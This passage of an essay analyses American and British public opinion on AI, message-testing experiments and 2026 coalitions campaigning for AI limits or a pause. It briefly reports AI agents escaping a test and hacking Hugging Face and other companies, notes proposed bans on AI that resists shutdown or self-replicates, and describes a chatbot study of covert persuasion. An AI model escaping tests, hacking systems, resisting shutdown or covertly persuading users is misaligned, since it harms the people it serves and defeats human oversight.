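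Company executives would also struggle to persuade the public of a positive vision for AI. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Amodei may be more popular than his rivals, but he would still have to overcome that distrust.

Hope can also work against a pause. In the Rethink Priorities survey, people who expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose one. Hope may be less of an obstacle to ordinary regulation. According to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*, 43 percent of those who expected AI to be very good for the country still thought the government had done too little to regulate it. These are only correlations, so it would take an experiment to find out whether making people more hopeful would change their view of a pause.

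### A large majority that may not change many votes

Public opinion on AI is one-sided, but there is much less evidence that people act on it. Rethink Priorities estimated in 2023 that 72 percent of adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, and that fewer than 10 percent worried a lot. When it asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, 42 percent chose nuclear war and 4 percent chose AI, the least chosen of the five specific causes listed. People who did worry were thinking more about general harm than about extinction.

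Those figures are old, and people are probably more worried now. But there is little evidence on how AI ranks against prices, health care or immigration when people vote. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81 percent of voters consider it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. That figure doesn't show how AI ranks against other issues, and including job protection in the question probably raised it.

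A made-up example shows why a politician might ignore a majority like this. Suppose a district's 100,000 voters divide as AP-NORC's sample did, so 64,000 think AI is moving too fast and 8,000 think it is moving too slowly. Suppose also that 1% of each group would change their vote over a candidate's position on the issue. A candidate who supports a slowdown gains 640 votes and loses 80, a net gain of 560. If an AI industry group then pays for advertisements that lose the candidate 1,000 votes, the candidate ends up 440 votes worse off, despite taking the side that eight times as many voters prefer.

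If campaigners persuaded another 10,000 voters that AI is moving too fast, the candidate would gain only 100 more votes at the same rate. If they instead got two in a hundred people on each side to vote on the issue, the net gain would double to 1,120 and offset the damage from the advertisements. A campaign with majority support therefore often gains more by getting its supporters to vote on the issue than by finding new supporters.

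Neither party has a clear lead on AI. AP-NORC found that 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks either party could gain by convincing people that it has the right approach. Many voters may need convincing that anyone can do anything about AI. A Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks taking his job, but "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Most people in the Future of Life Institute's survey expected superhuman AI to arrive.

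### Differences between groups and countries

Women are more cautious about AI than men. In 2023, men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause, and Balara reports a similar difference on careful development. Differences by age are less consistent. The oldest Americans supported a pause most in 2023, but by autumn 2026 AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among people over 60. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, link the change to fear about jobs.

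Party differences matter more to a legislator, and they seem to be growing. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found no clear effect of political identity on support for a pause. In September 2026, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a wider gap that month, with 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious. President Trump has argued against slowing down, and some Republicans may be following him, though these polls can't establish that. Safety rules divide the parties less. In Gallup's survey, 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans wanted to keep them even if that meant developing AI more slowly.

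A May 2026 Fox News poll found that voters wanted AI regulation but split almost evenly over coordinating it with other countries. Some voters who support domestic rules may therefore not support the treaty PauseAI wants.

People in many other countries are more hopeful about AI than Americans are. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) adds that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, 35 percent of Americans said AI's present effect on society was negative and 10 percent said it was positive, while most of the rest said it was mixed.

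People can be excited about AI and also want rules for it. But a campaign for a worldwide halt that relies on American pessimism will need different arguments in many other countries, where a positive vision might do better.

### What each strategy can use

Large majorities of both parties already support testing, audits and independent standards, even when the question mentions slower development, so experts who want these policies don't need to change many minds. This support also weakens Leicht's reason for keeping frontier safety out of the news, at least for rules that people can understand. It doesn't remove his worry that the same voters would settle for a worse rule. Experts may also have to defend the regulator, since 63 percent of voters in a Fox News poll lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

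Campaigners for a slowdown start with a majority too. In Quinnipiac's poll, 77 percent chose slowing down or stopping. Most of these people still need a reason to vote on the issue, and Republicans may also need one to disagree with their president.

About three in ten Americans prefer pausing AI development to slowing it down, and perhaps many more would accept a pause. For an organisation the size of PauseAI, that is a very large number of possible volunteers. To get a law or a treaty, a campaign for a pause would have to persuade many people who prefer a slowdown that it isn't enough, and win over voters who are doubtful about international coordination. MIRI has more persuading to do than PauseAI, because most people who tell pollsters they are concerned about survival have not said that they expect to die.

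Of the positive visions, Amodei's requires the most persuasion, because most Americans doubt that AI's benefits outweigh its harms and distrust the people promising them. A vision in which AI helps doctors, people keep control and workers keep their jobs would need much less. About eight in ten adults already want the government to make human control and protecting workers high priorities, while only about half want the same for promoting innovation. Plan A could also promise human control, but it would have trouble promising to protect workers, because nearly all jobs disappear in its story.

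## Which messages change minds

A positive vision of human control and secure jobs fits what most Americans already want. But liking a message doesn't necessarily make people more likely to act on it, and campaigners often choose messages by asking people which ones they find motivating.

People can be wrong about which messages will motivate them. Researchers at the London School of Economics (LSE) tested Facebook adverts for a talk by Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group. People had said that gentle, polite messages would motivate them, but LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* reports that a test on 350,000 people found the opposite. The adverts varied in tone and pictures, and the ones that worked best paired a firm instruction to act with images of climate damage. Responding to an advert takes little effort, but the test still measured people's actions rather than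 their predictions.

### Ratings, agreement and remembered change

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly drawn messages. Messages about jobs came first, those about children also did well, and those about extinction came last.

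Forcing people to choose stops them from giving every message top marks, but it makes the results only relative. One theme would come first and another last whether all 18 messages made people more likely to act or none did. There was no control group, so the test can't show whether reading about extinction changed anyone's views. Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. One badly received message, about an AI therapist that left its user unsure what was real, pulled down the average for mental health.

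Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why messages about extinction do badly: people push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and take less interest in dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They suspect that a line like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" gets attention but then makes most people dismiss it. These explanations are plausible, but their test didn't measure any of these reactions. Their focus groups also give a reason to doubt the winning theme. Participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely thought of political action as the answer, because they felt it was up to them to retrain.

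Asking whether people agree with a message has a similar problem, because they may have agreed before they read it. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed almost 6,200 Americans quotations without naming the speakers. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo that people who build AI must cultivate moral discernment, 38 percent with Sam Altman that AI would bring enormous gains through faster science, and 32 percent with Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. Few people are against moral discernment, so the Pope's high score doesn't mean that he changed any minds. The results are more useful for writing a positive vision, because they suggest that voters prefer hearing about scientific progress to hearing that they have a duty to welcome AI.

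Some researchers ask people directly whether a text changed their views. In a pilot study by Wilson, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risks, and 79 percent then said they were more concerned. But people may misremember what they thought before, and they can usually guess which answer the researcher hopes for.

Asking people the same question before and after they hear a message is a better test of whether it changes their minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) did this at the Harvard talk on MIRI's book, and matched both sets of answers for 89 of about 180 people. It asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unhindered. The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the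 subject beforehand, it rose by 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts gave a higher answer afterwards, and two gave a lower one.

The newcomers' responses are somewhat encouraging for MIRI, but there were only 15 newcomers. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers, so people who had just listened to him may have felt obliged to give a higher number. There was also no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from his arguments.

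### Hope about AI and hope about a remedy

A survey experiment avoids most of these problems, because chance decides who reads which text.

Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, ran an experiment with 1,200 Americans. Three groups each read a different article explaining that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control, and a fourth served as the control group. One article focused on the danger, another on promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope. The article focused on danger raised people's estimates of the risk most. Of those who read it, 9 percent gave extinction risk the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2 percent of the control group.

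That article also increased support for a six-month pause the most. People who felt afraid while reading were more likely to support the pause, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to. All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator modelled on the agency that approves medicines, and the differences between them were small enough to be chance. Belief that regulation would work seemed to matter even more than fear. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and because it used one article for each emotion, some other feature of the writing could explain part of the result.

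The hopeful article in that study was about reducing the danger, but three other experiments tested hope about AI itself. In May 2024, American researchers gave about 1,700 people a roughly 400-word mock news article on either the benefits or the risks of AI for health care, jobs, education and public safety. Another 1,330 people read only a definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, the risk article lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points, while the benefit article raised it by 0.24. The risk article also made people more likely to agree that scientists should understand all the future problems before releasing more AI, which is close to the argument for a pause. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, so these effects apply to fairly attentive readers.

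Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, studied 2,142 Americans. Some read about energy that AI could save, some about energy it uses, and a control group read neither. On a scale from −100 to 100 for belief that AI would help the environment, the positive text raised scores by 20.5 points and the negative text lowered them by 29.4. It made little difference whether the information came from a scientist or a journalist.

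*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a fictional politician's statement about AI, automation and the economy. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted job losses and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two. In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene.

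The table compares how the texts in these four experiments affected support for rules or government action.

| Experiment | Subject of the hopeful text | Effect of the hopeful text | Effect of the worrying text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johanna | Efforts to reduce the danger | More support for a regulator | More support, by a similar amount |
| Mock news articles, 2024 | AI's benefits | No drop in support for federal regulation | Up 0.21 on a seven-point scale |
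| Brodeur and colleagues | Energy that AI can save | Down 4.2 on a 200-point scale, possibly by chance | Up 5.4 |
| Battiston and colleagues | Productivity and new jobs | 2.6 percentage points fewer wanted intervention | 6.7 points more |

There is only limited evidence that praising AI reduces support for rules. Brodeur and colleagues say in their abstract that positive messages lowered support for regulation, but a drop that large would still appear about 7 times in 100 if the messages had no effect. Battiston and colleagues found a clearer but small drop, though their question about intervention could also cover government help for AI. When they asked people to choose specific policies from a list, even the optimistic statement slightly raised support for constraints on big technology companies. Warnings had a more consistent effect, increasing support in all four experiments.

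A simple model shows why the two kinds of hope might work differently. Suppose a voter expects AI to do an amount of harm H if there is no rule. The voter thinks the rule has a chance p of preventing that harm, and expects it to delay benefits worth B. The voter should support the rule if

p × H > B.

A warning raises H, and news of a workable safeguard raises p. Praise for AI raises B and may also lower H, both of which make the rule less attractive. Suppose H is 10, p is 0.1 and B is 2. The voter opposes the rule because 0.1 × 10 is 1, which is less than B. Warnings alone would have to more than double H to win the voter's support. Raising p to 0.3 would also win it, because 0.3 × 10 is 3. If the voter thinks p is zero, no warning will help.

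Few voters reason this carefully, but the model shows which positive visions suit a campaign for rules. Amodei's essay mostly raises B. Keep The Future Human promises people most of the benefits from safer kinds of AI, which lowers the B that a voter would give up by blocking the rest. Buterin's air testers and hardware controls could raise p, because readers can picture how they would work.

### When fear works

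Most psychological research on frightening messages concerns health. *Appealing to Fear*, a 2015 meta-analysis of 127 papers by Tannenbaum and colleagues, found that such messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by about 0.29 standard deviations on average, a moderate effect. They worked better when they also told people what to do and assured them that they could do it, and better for a single act than for a habit. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear backfired, which is evidence against the worry that reminders of death generally make people defensive. But an ordinary health message warns of a danger that the reader can escape, so these results may not apply to MIRI's title, which warns that everyone will die.

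The research on remedies applies only partly to AI. A frightened smoker can quit, but a frightened voter who emails a senator needs that senator to persuade the Senate and the president, who would then have to persuade China. The chance that the email works shrinks with every step. A campaigner can avoid this problem by asking for something smaller that the voter can complete, such as a call to one legislator before a vote on a testing bill. That is easier for a campaign with modest demands than for one that says only a worldwide halt is enough.

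Whether hope goes along with action on climate change also depends on what people are hopeful about. In a 2012 survey of young people in Sweden, Maria Ojala found that those who trusted in what people could do about climate change tended to behave in greener ways, while those who were hopeful because they doubted the problem tended to do less. This is only a correlation, but it fits the difference between hope in a safeguard and hope that AI will turn out well by itself. Brodeur and colleagues also cite a review of 47 studies in which messages about environmental harm affected people's stated attitudes more than messages about gains did.

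Frightening messages also have to be believable. Johanna's readers found the frightening article less credible than the others, which weakened its effect. The polling firm Engagious found the same problem in focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who reacted to scripts as they heard them. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a July script that quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The August script replaced the warnings with the story of how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks now seemed plausible to them.

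The firm had also changed other parts of the script and had no control group, so the story may not explain the whole result. Still, the result makes sense, because a real incident is harder to dismiss as science fiction than a prediction. Campaigners can't schedule such incidents, but they can have a clear account ready when one occurs.

Engagious also tested an optimistic script, which promised rapid progress in health, longevity, food and the economy. Most of it failed to persuade people because they didn't believe the claims. The firm wrote the script to represent opponents of regulation, so it may not have been the most attractive vision, and it didn't connect the benefits to any safety rule. Still, a speaker who plans to open with such promises would do well to test first whether the audience believes them. The same groups supported six specific safety measures in July whether or not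 they worried about catastrophe, so a campaigner who wants only those measures may not need to mention extinction.

Some critics, including Gebru and colleagues in 2023, have argued that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI already does. Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues at the University of Zurich tested this claim in a PNAS paper, *Existential Risk Narratives About Artificial Intelligence Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*. According to *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* in Neuroscience News, they ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its present effects on society, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about bias, disinformation or lost jobs. Participants worried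 more about these present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

So a campaigner can warn an audience about both kinds of harm without concern about one reducing concern about the other. The experiments don't rule out one harm distracting from the other in newspapers or legislatures, where front-page space and committee hearings are limited.

### How much an effect is worth

Researchers often report the effect of a message in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread around the average. To convert this into votes, suppose that attitudes follow a bell curve, and that everyone above a certain point supports a policy. If s is the share who support it now, and a message moves everyone by d standard deviations, the new share is

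Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + d),

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Starting from 50 percent, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations raises support to about 54 percent, and a shift of 0.36 raises it to about 64 percent. The gain is smaller where support is already high. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent wanted independent safety standards, and a shift of 0.1 would raise that only to about 88 percent. A persuasive message can therefore win over more people on a contested demand, such as a pause, than on a rule nearly everyone likes.

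These gains assume that everyone reads the message, as people do in survey experiments because researchers pay them to. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured what can happen when people are less attentive. They built a chatbot and randomly divided 3,160 registered voters who used it into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued with them about the payment.

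Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. When the researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a yes-or-no vote, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points. The formula predicts about 1 and 14 points, so it is only a rough guide. The open conversation may have had a larger effect than predicted because many people were close to the dividing line between support and opposition.

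The covert version did badly partly because the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and conversation prompts to create more openings, four in ten people in that group never saw the chatbot mention basic income. Adjusting for this, the researchers still estimated an effect of only 0.068 on people who received its arguments. A passing remark in a conversation about something else persuades much less than an argument that has someone's full attention.

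Effects also fade over time. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards. In a separate test, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. This shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations at first, and about 60 percent of that shift (0.101) remained three weeks later.

A campaigner can use these figures for a rough forecast. Suppose an article moves attentive readers by 0.36 standard deviations, one voter in ten reads it attentively, and 60 percent of the effect lasts. The average shift across all voters is 0.36 × 0.1 × 0.6, or about 0.02 standard deviations, which raises support from 50 percent to just under 51 percent. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and it is generous for an organisation of PauseAI's size.

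The experiment doesn't show that every survey result shrinks tenfold in real life, because the chatbot hid its purpose, while PauseAI and MIRI argue openly and can keep an audience's attention for an hour at a talk. But campaigns, like the covert chatbot, have difficulty reaching people who were thinking about something else. Finding an audience may matter more for campaigns than choosing between a warning and a vision.

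### From agreeing to acting

People persuaded by a campaign may still not act. Battiston and colleagues let all participants in their experiment choose among an optimistic, a pessimistic and a balanced petition, then gave them a link to sign the one they chose on Change.org. Almost 43 percent said they intended to sign, but only about 3 percent did, so a campaign that counted intentions would have overestimated the number of signatures about fourteenfold.

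Of those who signed, 52 percent chose the balanced petition, which called for both supporting AI and protecting workers, while 36 percent chose the pessimistic one and 12 percent the optimistic one. But reading either the optimistic or the balanced statement made people about 3 percentage points less willing to sign anything. Perhaps people who hear that AI could go either way become less sure that they need to act. If so, a mixed message could appeal to the most active people but leave fewer people active.

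Conversation with a chatbot can get many more people to sign a petition. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Chatbots tried to persuade some participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, and talked with others about something neutral. The persuasive conversations lasted about seven minutes and raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The participants were paid, though, and the researchers acknowledge that it may be hard to get people to have such conversations otherwise.

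In the second experiment, the chatbots used eight strategies, and the researchers found no evidence that those with a bigger effect on attitudes also had a bigger effect on signing. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes, but it raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and a combination of all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Eight strategies are too few to rule out a moderate link between the two effects, but the researchers also found no link in the first experiment, which compared 15 versions.

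The researchers also found that attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already did. AI campaigners can use this, because most Americans already think AI is moving too fast. A specific request, with help in carrying it out, may do more to get these people to act than another warning about the dangers. PauseAI's one-minute email tool is a sensible idea by this standard.

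*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial by Social Change Lab, a British research organisation that studies activism. In March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

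Extinction came last here too, which supports Trippenbach and colleagues. Jobs did less well than in their American test, so it would be risky to base an American campaign on the British ranking, or a British campaign on the American one. The index doesn't measure how many people signed after reading about each harm. The finding about anger is a problem for both frightening and hopeful messages. People usually get angry when someone is to blame, and a campaign that blames AI companies may lose the support of their employees.

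Other climate research suggests that people pay attention to what those around them are doing. Sinclair, Mann and Falk (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested 17 ways of encouraging action on 7,624 people. Those that stressed social relevance did best at getting people to share news articles. Brodeur and colleagues cite a review of more than 430 studies in which interventions increased environmentally friendly behaviour by 2 to 12 percentage points. Financial incentives and comparisons with other people worked best, and education was among the least effective methods. Campaigners for either strategy could use such comparisons, for example by telling people how many of their neighbours have already written to their representative.

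### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have compared a demand for a pause, a positive vision and a combination of the two, and then measured what people did later. Battiston and colleagues came closest, since they tested hope, warning and a mixture and recorded real signatures, but their texts were about the economy and none asked for a pause. Johanna asked about a pause but recorded only opinions and intentions, and the hopeful article in that study described safety work rather than a desirable future.

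Such an experiment would need four groups, including one that read nothing about AI, and a real opportunity to act a few weeks later. It would also need many participants, because so few people act. If 3 percent of one group and 4 percent of another sign a petition, researchers need about 5,300 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, or more than 21,000 across four groups. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* budgeted for about 1,600 participants across eight groups, or at most about 200 in each.

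A large campaign could cheaply test messages on its own mailing list. It could randomly assign supporters to receive a message about the danger, a message about the future they could have, or both, each with the same request to write to a legislator about a bill. The results would apply only to existing supporters, and a positive vision might still be better at recruiting new ones. The test would still be useful because existing supporters are the people most likely to write.

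## How coalitions form and what divides them

Few AI safety groups have enough members to pressure legislators, so most look for partners that do, such as unions, churches and environmental organisations. Two coalitions did this differently in 2026. In March, the Future of Life Institute helped unite the left and right behind a list of principles. In October, a new organisation with roots in climate, labour and civil rights campaigns called on people to walk out of classes and workplaces to demand a freeze on AI development.

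### A declaration for left and right

*This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the groups behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration wrote it at several workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify it. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) now lists 908 people and 313 organisations. The organisations include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies, Progressive Democrats of America, and AI safety groups such as ControlAI, Encode and PauseAI. The large membership organisations matter more than the total, because the list also includes a photographer's business and a travel agent and repeats several names. The individuals include the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division.

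The signatories say people should stay in charge of AI, decide what to delegate to it and share in the wealth it creates. They repeat the institute's 2025 demand to prohibit superintelligence, and would also ban AI systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves without human involvement, control weapons of mass destruction or resist shutdown. They reject legal personhood for AI, government bailouts for AI companies and products that exploit children's emotional attachment. They would also allow criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

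The Declaration combines a positive vision with restrictions, but the restrictions are much more specific. Its preamble describes AI tools that strengthen families and create "unprecedented health and prosperity", and Max Tegmark told Dawn that AI has "incredible opportunities to help humanity flourish". The principle on shared prosperity says only that people should share the benefits broadly. It doesn't mention a tax, a dividend or a public fund, so a legislator would have to invent a policy for sharing the wealth. Nine of the 33 principles have titles beginning with "No", and a legislator could start drafting a ban on self-replicating systems from the text.

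### Why partners can share a veto

Groups that oppose something for different reasons can agree to stop it more easily than they can agree on what should replace it. A teachers' union may fear for its members' jobs, an evangelical church may object to machines imitating people, and an AI safety group may expect extinction. Each would prefer no superintelligence to the kind that companies seem likely to build, so all three can support a prohibition without discussing their reasons. If they had to choose an economic policy for a world with powerful AI, the union might want stronger bargaining rights and the church might want one parent to be able to stay at home, so each would have to give something up to reach an agreement.

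A rough calculation shows how quickly agreement becomes less likely as a coalition adds partners and demands. If five partners each have a 90 percent chance of accepting any given demand, and each decision is independent, the chance that all five accept one demand is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. The chance that they all accept a programme of four demands is 0.59⁴, or about 12 percent. Real partners bargain, and one may accept a demand they dislike in return for one they want. But bargaining takes time and trust, and a new coalition has little of either.

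Hundreds of organisations signed a list of 33 principles, but most of these are limits on AI companies, so the signatories give up nothing by supporting them. Partners also added reservations where the principles would have to become a programme. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the main American union federation, supported the "spirit" of the principles but attached its own statement asking for stronger collective bargaining, copyright protection and a say for workers in AI research, none of which is in the shared text. Project Liberty Institute, which campaigns for a fairer internet, signed with a note that the provisions on liability and competition would need more work. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) prints that note in full among the endorsements.

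A coalition that agrees to ban superintelligence can also put off arguing about whether it should ever be built, as long as nobody is close to meeting the conditions for lifting the ban. The ban would last until there is broad scientific agreement and strong public approval, but the signatories haven't said who would decide whether either condition had been met. If a company announced a safe design, the AI safety groups might be satisfied while the churches still objected to building superintelligence at all.

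### The walkout of 20 October

Irreplaceable, the organisation behind the walkout, launched in August 2026. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions founded it to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and win federal legislation. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* eventually listed 22 partners. Most are progressive groups, such as the Sunrise Movement, Women's March, National Nurses United and Food & Water Watch. Three are AI safety campaigns: Humans in Control, Evitable and Stop the AI Race. No church or conservative organisation is on the list. Public Citizen and Evitable belong to both coalitions.

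Supporters of the slogan "Freeze AI Now" explained it in different ways. Organisers in Boston wanted a national freeze and more public participation in decisions about AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026). In a workshop invitation, *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), organisers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked more specifically for a pause until there was a plan for "safety, public oversight, and shared benefits". The partners could therefore demand the freeze together and settle the plan later.

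Even the veto hid some disagreement. A national freeze would stop American companies whatever China did, and PauseAI says it never asks for a unilateral pause. Humans in Control (2026) describes its main goal as a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people can't control. Stop the AI Race (2026) asks the heads of the leading companies to say publicly that they would pause if every other major AI company did. All three AI safety partners could march for a "freeze", but Congress would have to choose between a law that binds American companies immediately and one that takes effect only once other countries join.

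### How many people came

The walkout reached many places but drew small crowds where reporters counted them. KQED reports rallies across 50 American cities and campuses, with about two dozen people outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) describes dozens at the State University of New York at Purchase. If each of 50 sites had drawn between 25 and 100 people, the total would have been between 1,250 and 5,000. The organisers had invited comparison with the 1982 rally for a nuclear freeze, which they say brought a million people to Central Park.

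AI safety groups have also struggled to draw large crowds in San Francisco. On 21 March 2026, Stop the AI Race marched to the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported dozens of people, while Transformer estimated between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. Only about two dozen people came to the 17 September rally covered in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026), although alarming news about AI agents had been widespread for two weeks.

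London is the exception. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI's British chapter, recalls in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) that two people attended the group's first British protest in 2023. By February 2026, more than 300 people were marching past the offices of AI companies. In November, hundreds marched for a pause, according to Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, while *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) puts the crowd at around 1,000. The two accounts differ, but by either one the march was among the largest protests that an AI safety group has led.

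Transformer quotes Alex McCoy of Humans First predicting that talk of extinction would never bring hundreds of people to a protest, and that the protests that matter would be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. The November march in London contradicts his first prediction, since the marchers Anadolu interviewed had come because of extinction. The second is still open. On 5 December, Extinction Rebellion and the campaign group Pull The Plug led a London march about AI's present harms, which Mills reports drew hundreds. In San Francisco, the broad coalition's October crowd was about the same size as the AI safety group's September crowd.

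These comparisons are rough, because the walkout fell on a working Tuesday and divided its supporters among 50 places, while the London marches were on Saturdays in one place. Still, a long list of partners didn't produce a large crowd by itself. Partner organisations also have to ask their members to come, which takes much more effort than lending a logo.

News about AI may bring in more people than partners do. Miller told Foot that PauseAI's British chapter had grown steadily for three years until "suddenly last week it has all completely changed". AI agents had hacked companies, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, had warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Tens of thousands of people signed up within days. If at least 20,000 did, even a crowd of 1,000 in November was at most one in twenty of them.

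A broad message can also put people off. The writer Robin Sloan joined a San Francisco march in July because its request to company heads was so precise. He writes in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) that he would have stayed away from a march about the "diffuse concept" that AI is bad. This is only one marcher's account, but organisers who add causes should count the people they lose as well as the people they gain.

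### Whether existential risk kept its place

Leicht predicted that more popular causes would push existential risk aside in any broad movement. A comparison of where each concern appears in the two coalitions only partly supports his prediction.

| Concern | The Declaration | The walkout |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Never named, but the signatories would prohibit superintelligence and self-replicating AI | Prominent on the website, in quotations from people who work at AI companies |
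| Jobs | A warning in the preamble, with no specific protection for workers | On the website, and a reason students gave for coming |
| Children and learning | Several principles, including safety tests for chatbots | Students worried that people were losing the ability to write |
| Data centres | Never named | On placards in San Francisco |

In the Declaration, the AI safety groups kept the rule they wanted but dropped their argument for it. That is probably a good compromise if the coalition wants a law, since the law would bind companies whatever legislators' reasons for passing it. It is a worse one if legislators later have to choose between the principles, because someone who signed mainly to protect children could accept a law on chatbots as a victory and stop there.

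By contrast, Irreplaceable put extinction near the top of its website, mostly quoting the industry's own staff, as evidence that the companies are reckless. A recruitment notice lists the group's three aims: preventing superintelligence, protecting freedoms and sharing AI's economic benefits. But the students News 12 interviewed talked about jobs and education, and one placard outside OpenAI read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". A member of Congress who asked voters at the rally what they wanted might not have heard a limit on frontier training first.

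In London, campaigners concerned about extinction and those concerned about other harms from AI marched separately. PauseAI's supporters talked about extinction in November. Two weeks later, Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invited people to protest against misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage. It called for democratic regulation and didn't mention extinction. Separate marches let each group keep its own message, but they also let ministers answer one group and ignore the other.

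Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that climate groups can use very different tactics because they share the overall goal of slowing and reversing global heating. She thinks AI groups might find a similar goal if they met regularly. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who works on AI safety, expects that people with a poor understanding of the problem would dominate such an alliance, citing the argument over data centres' water use. He has a point, since a campaigner who thinks water is the main danger will be satisfied by a data centre that uses less of it. A shared goal of limiting new computing power would suit both sides better, though for different reasons.

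### What extreme members do to moderate ones

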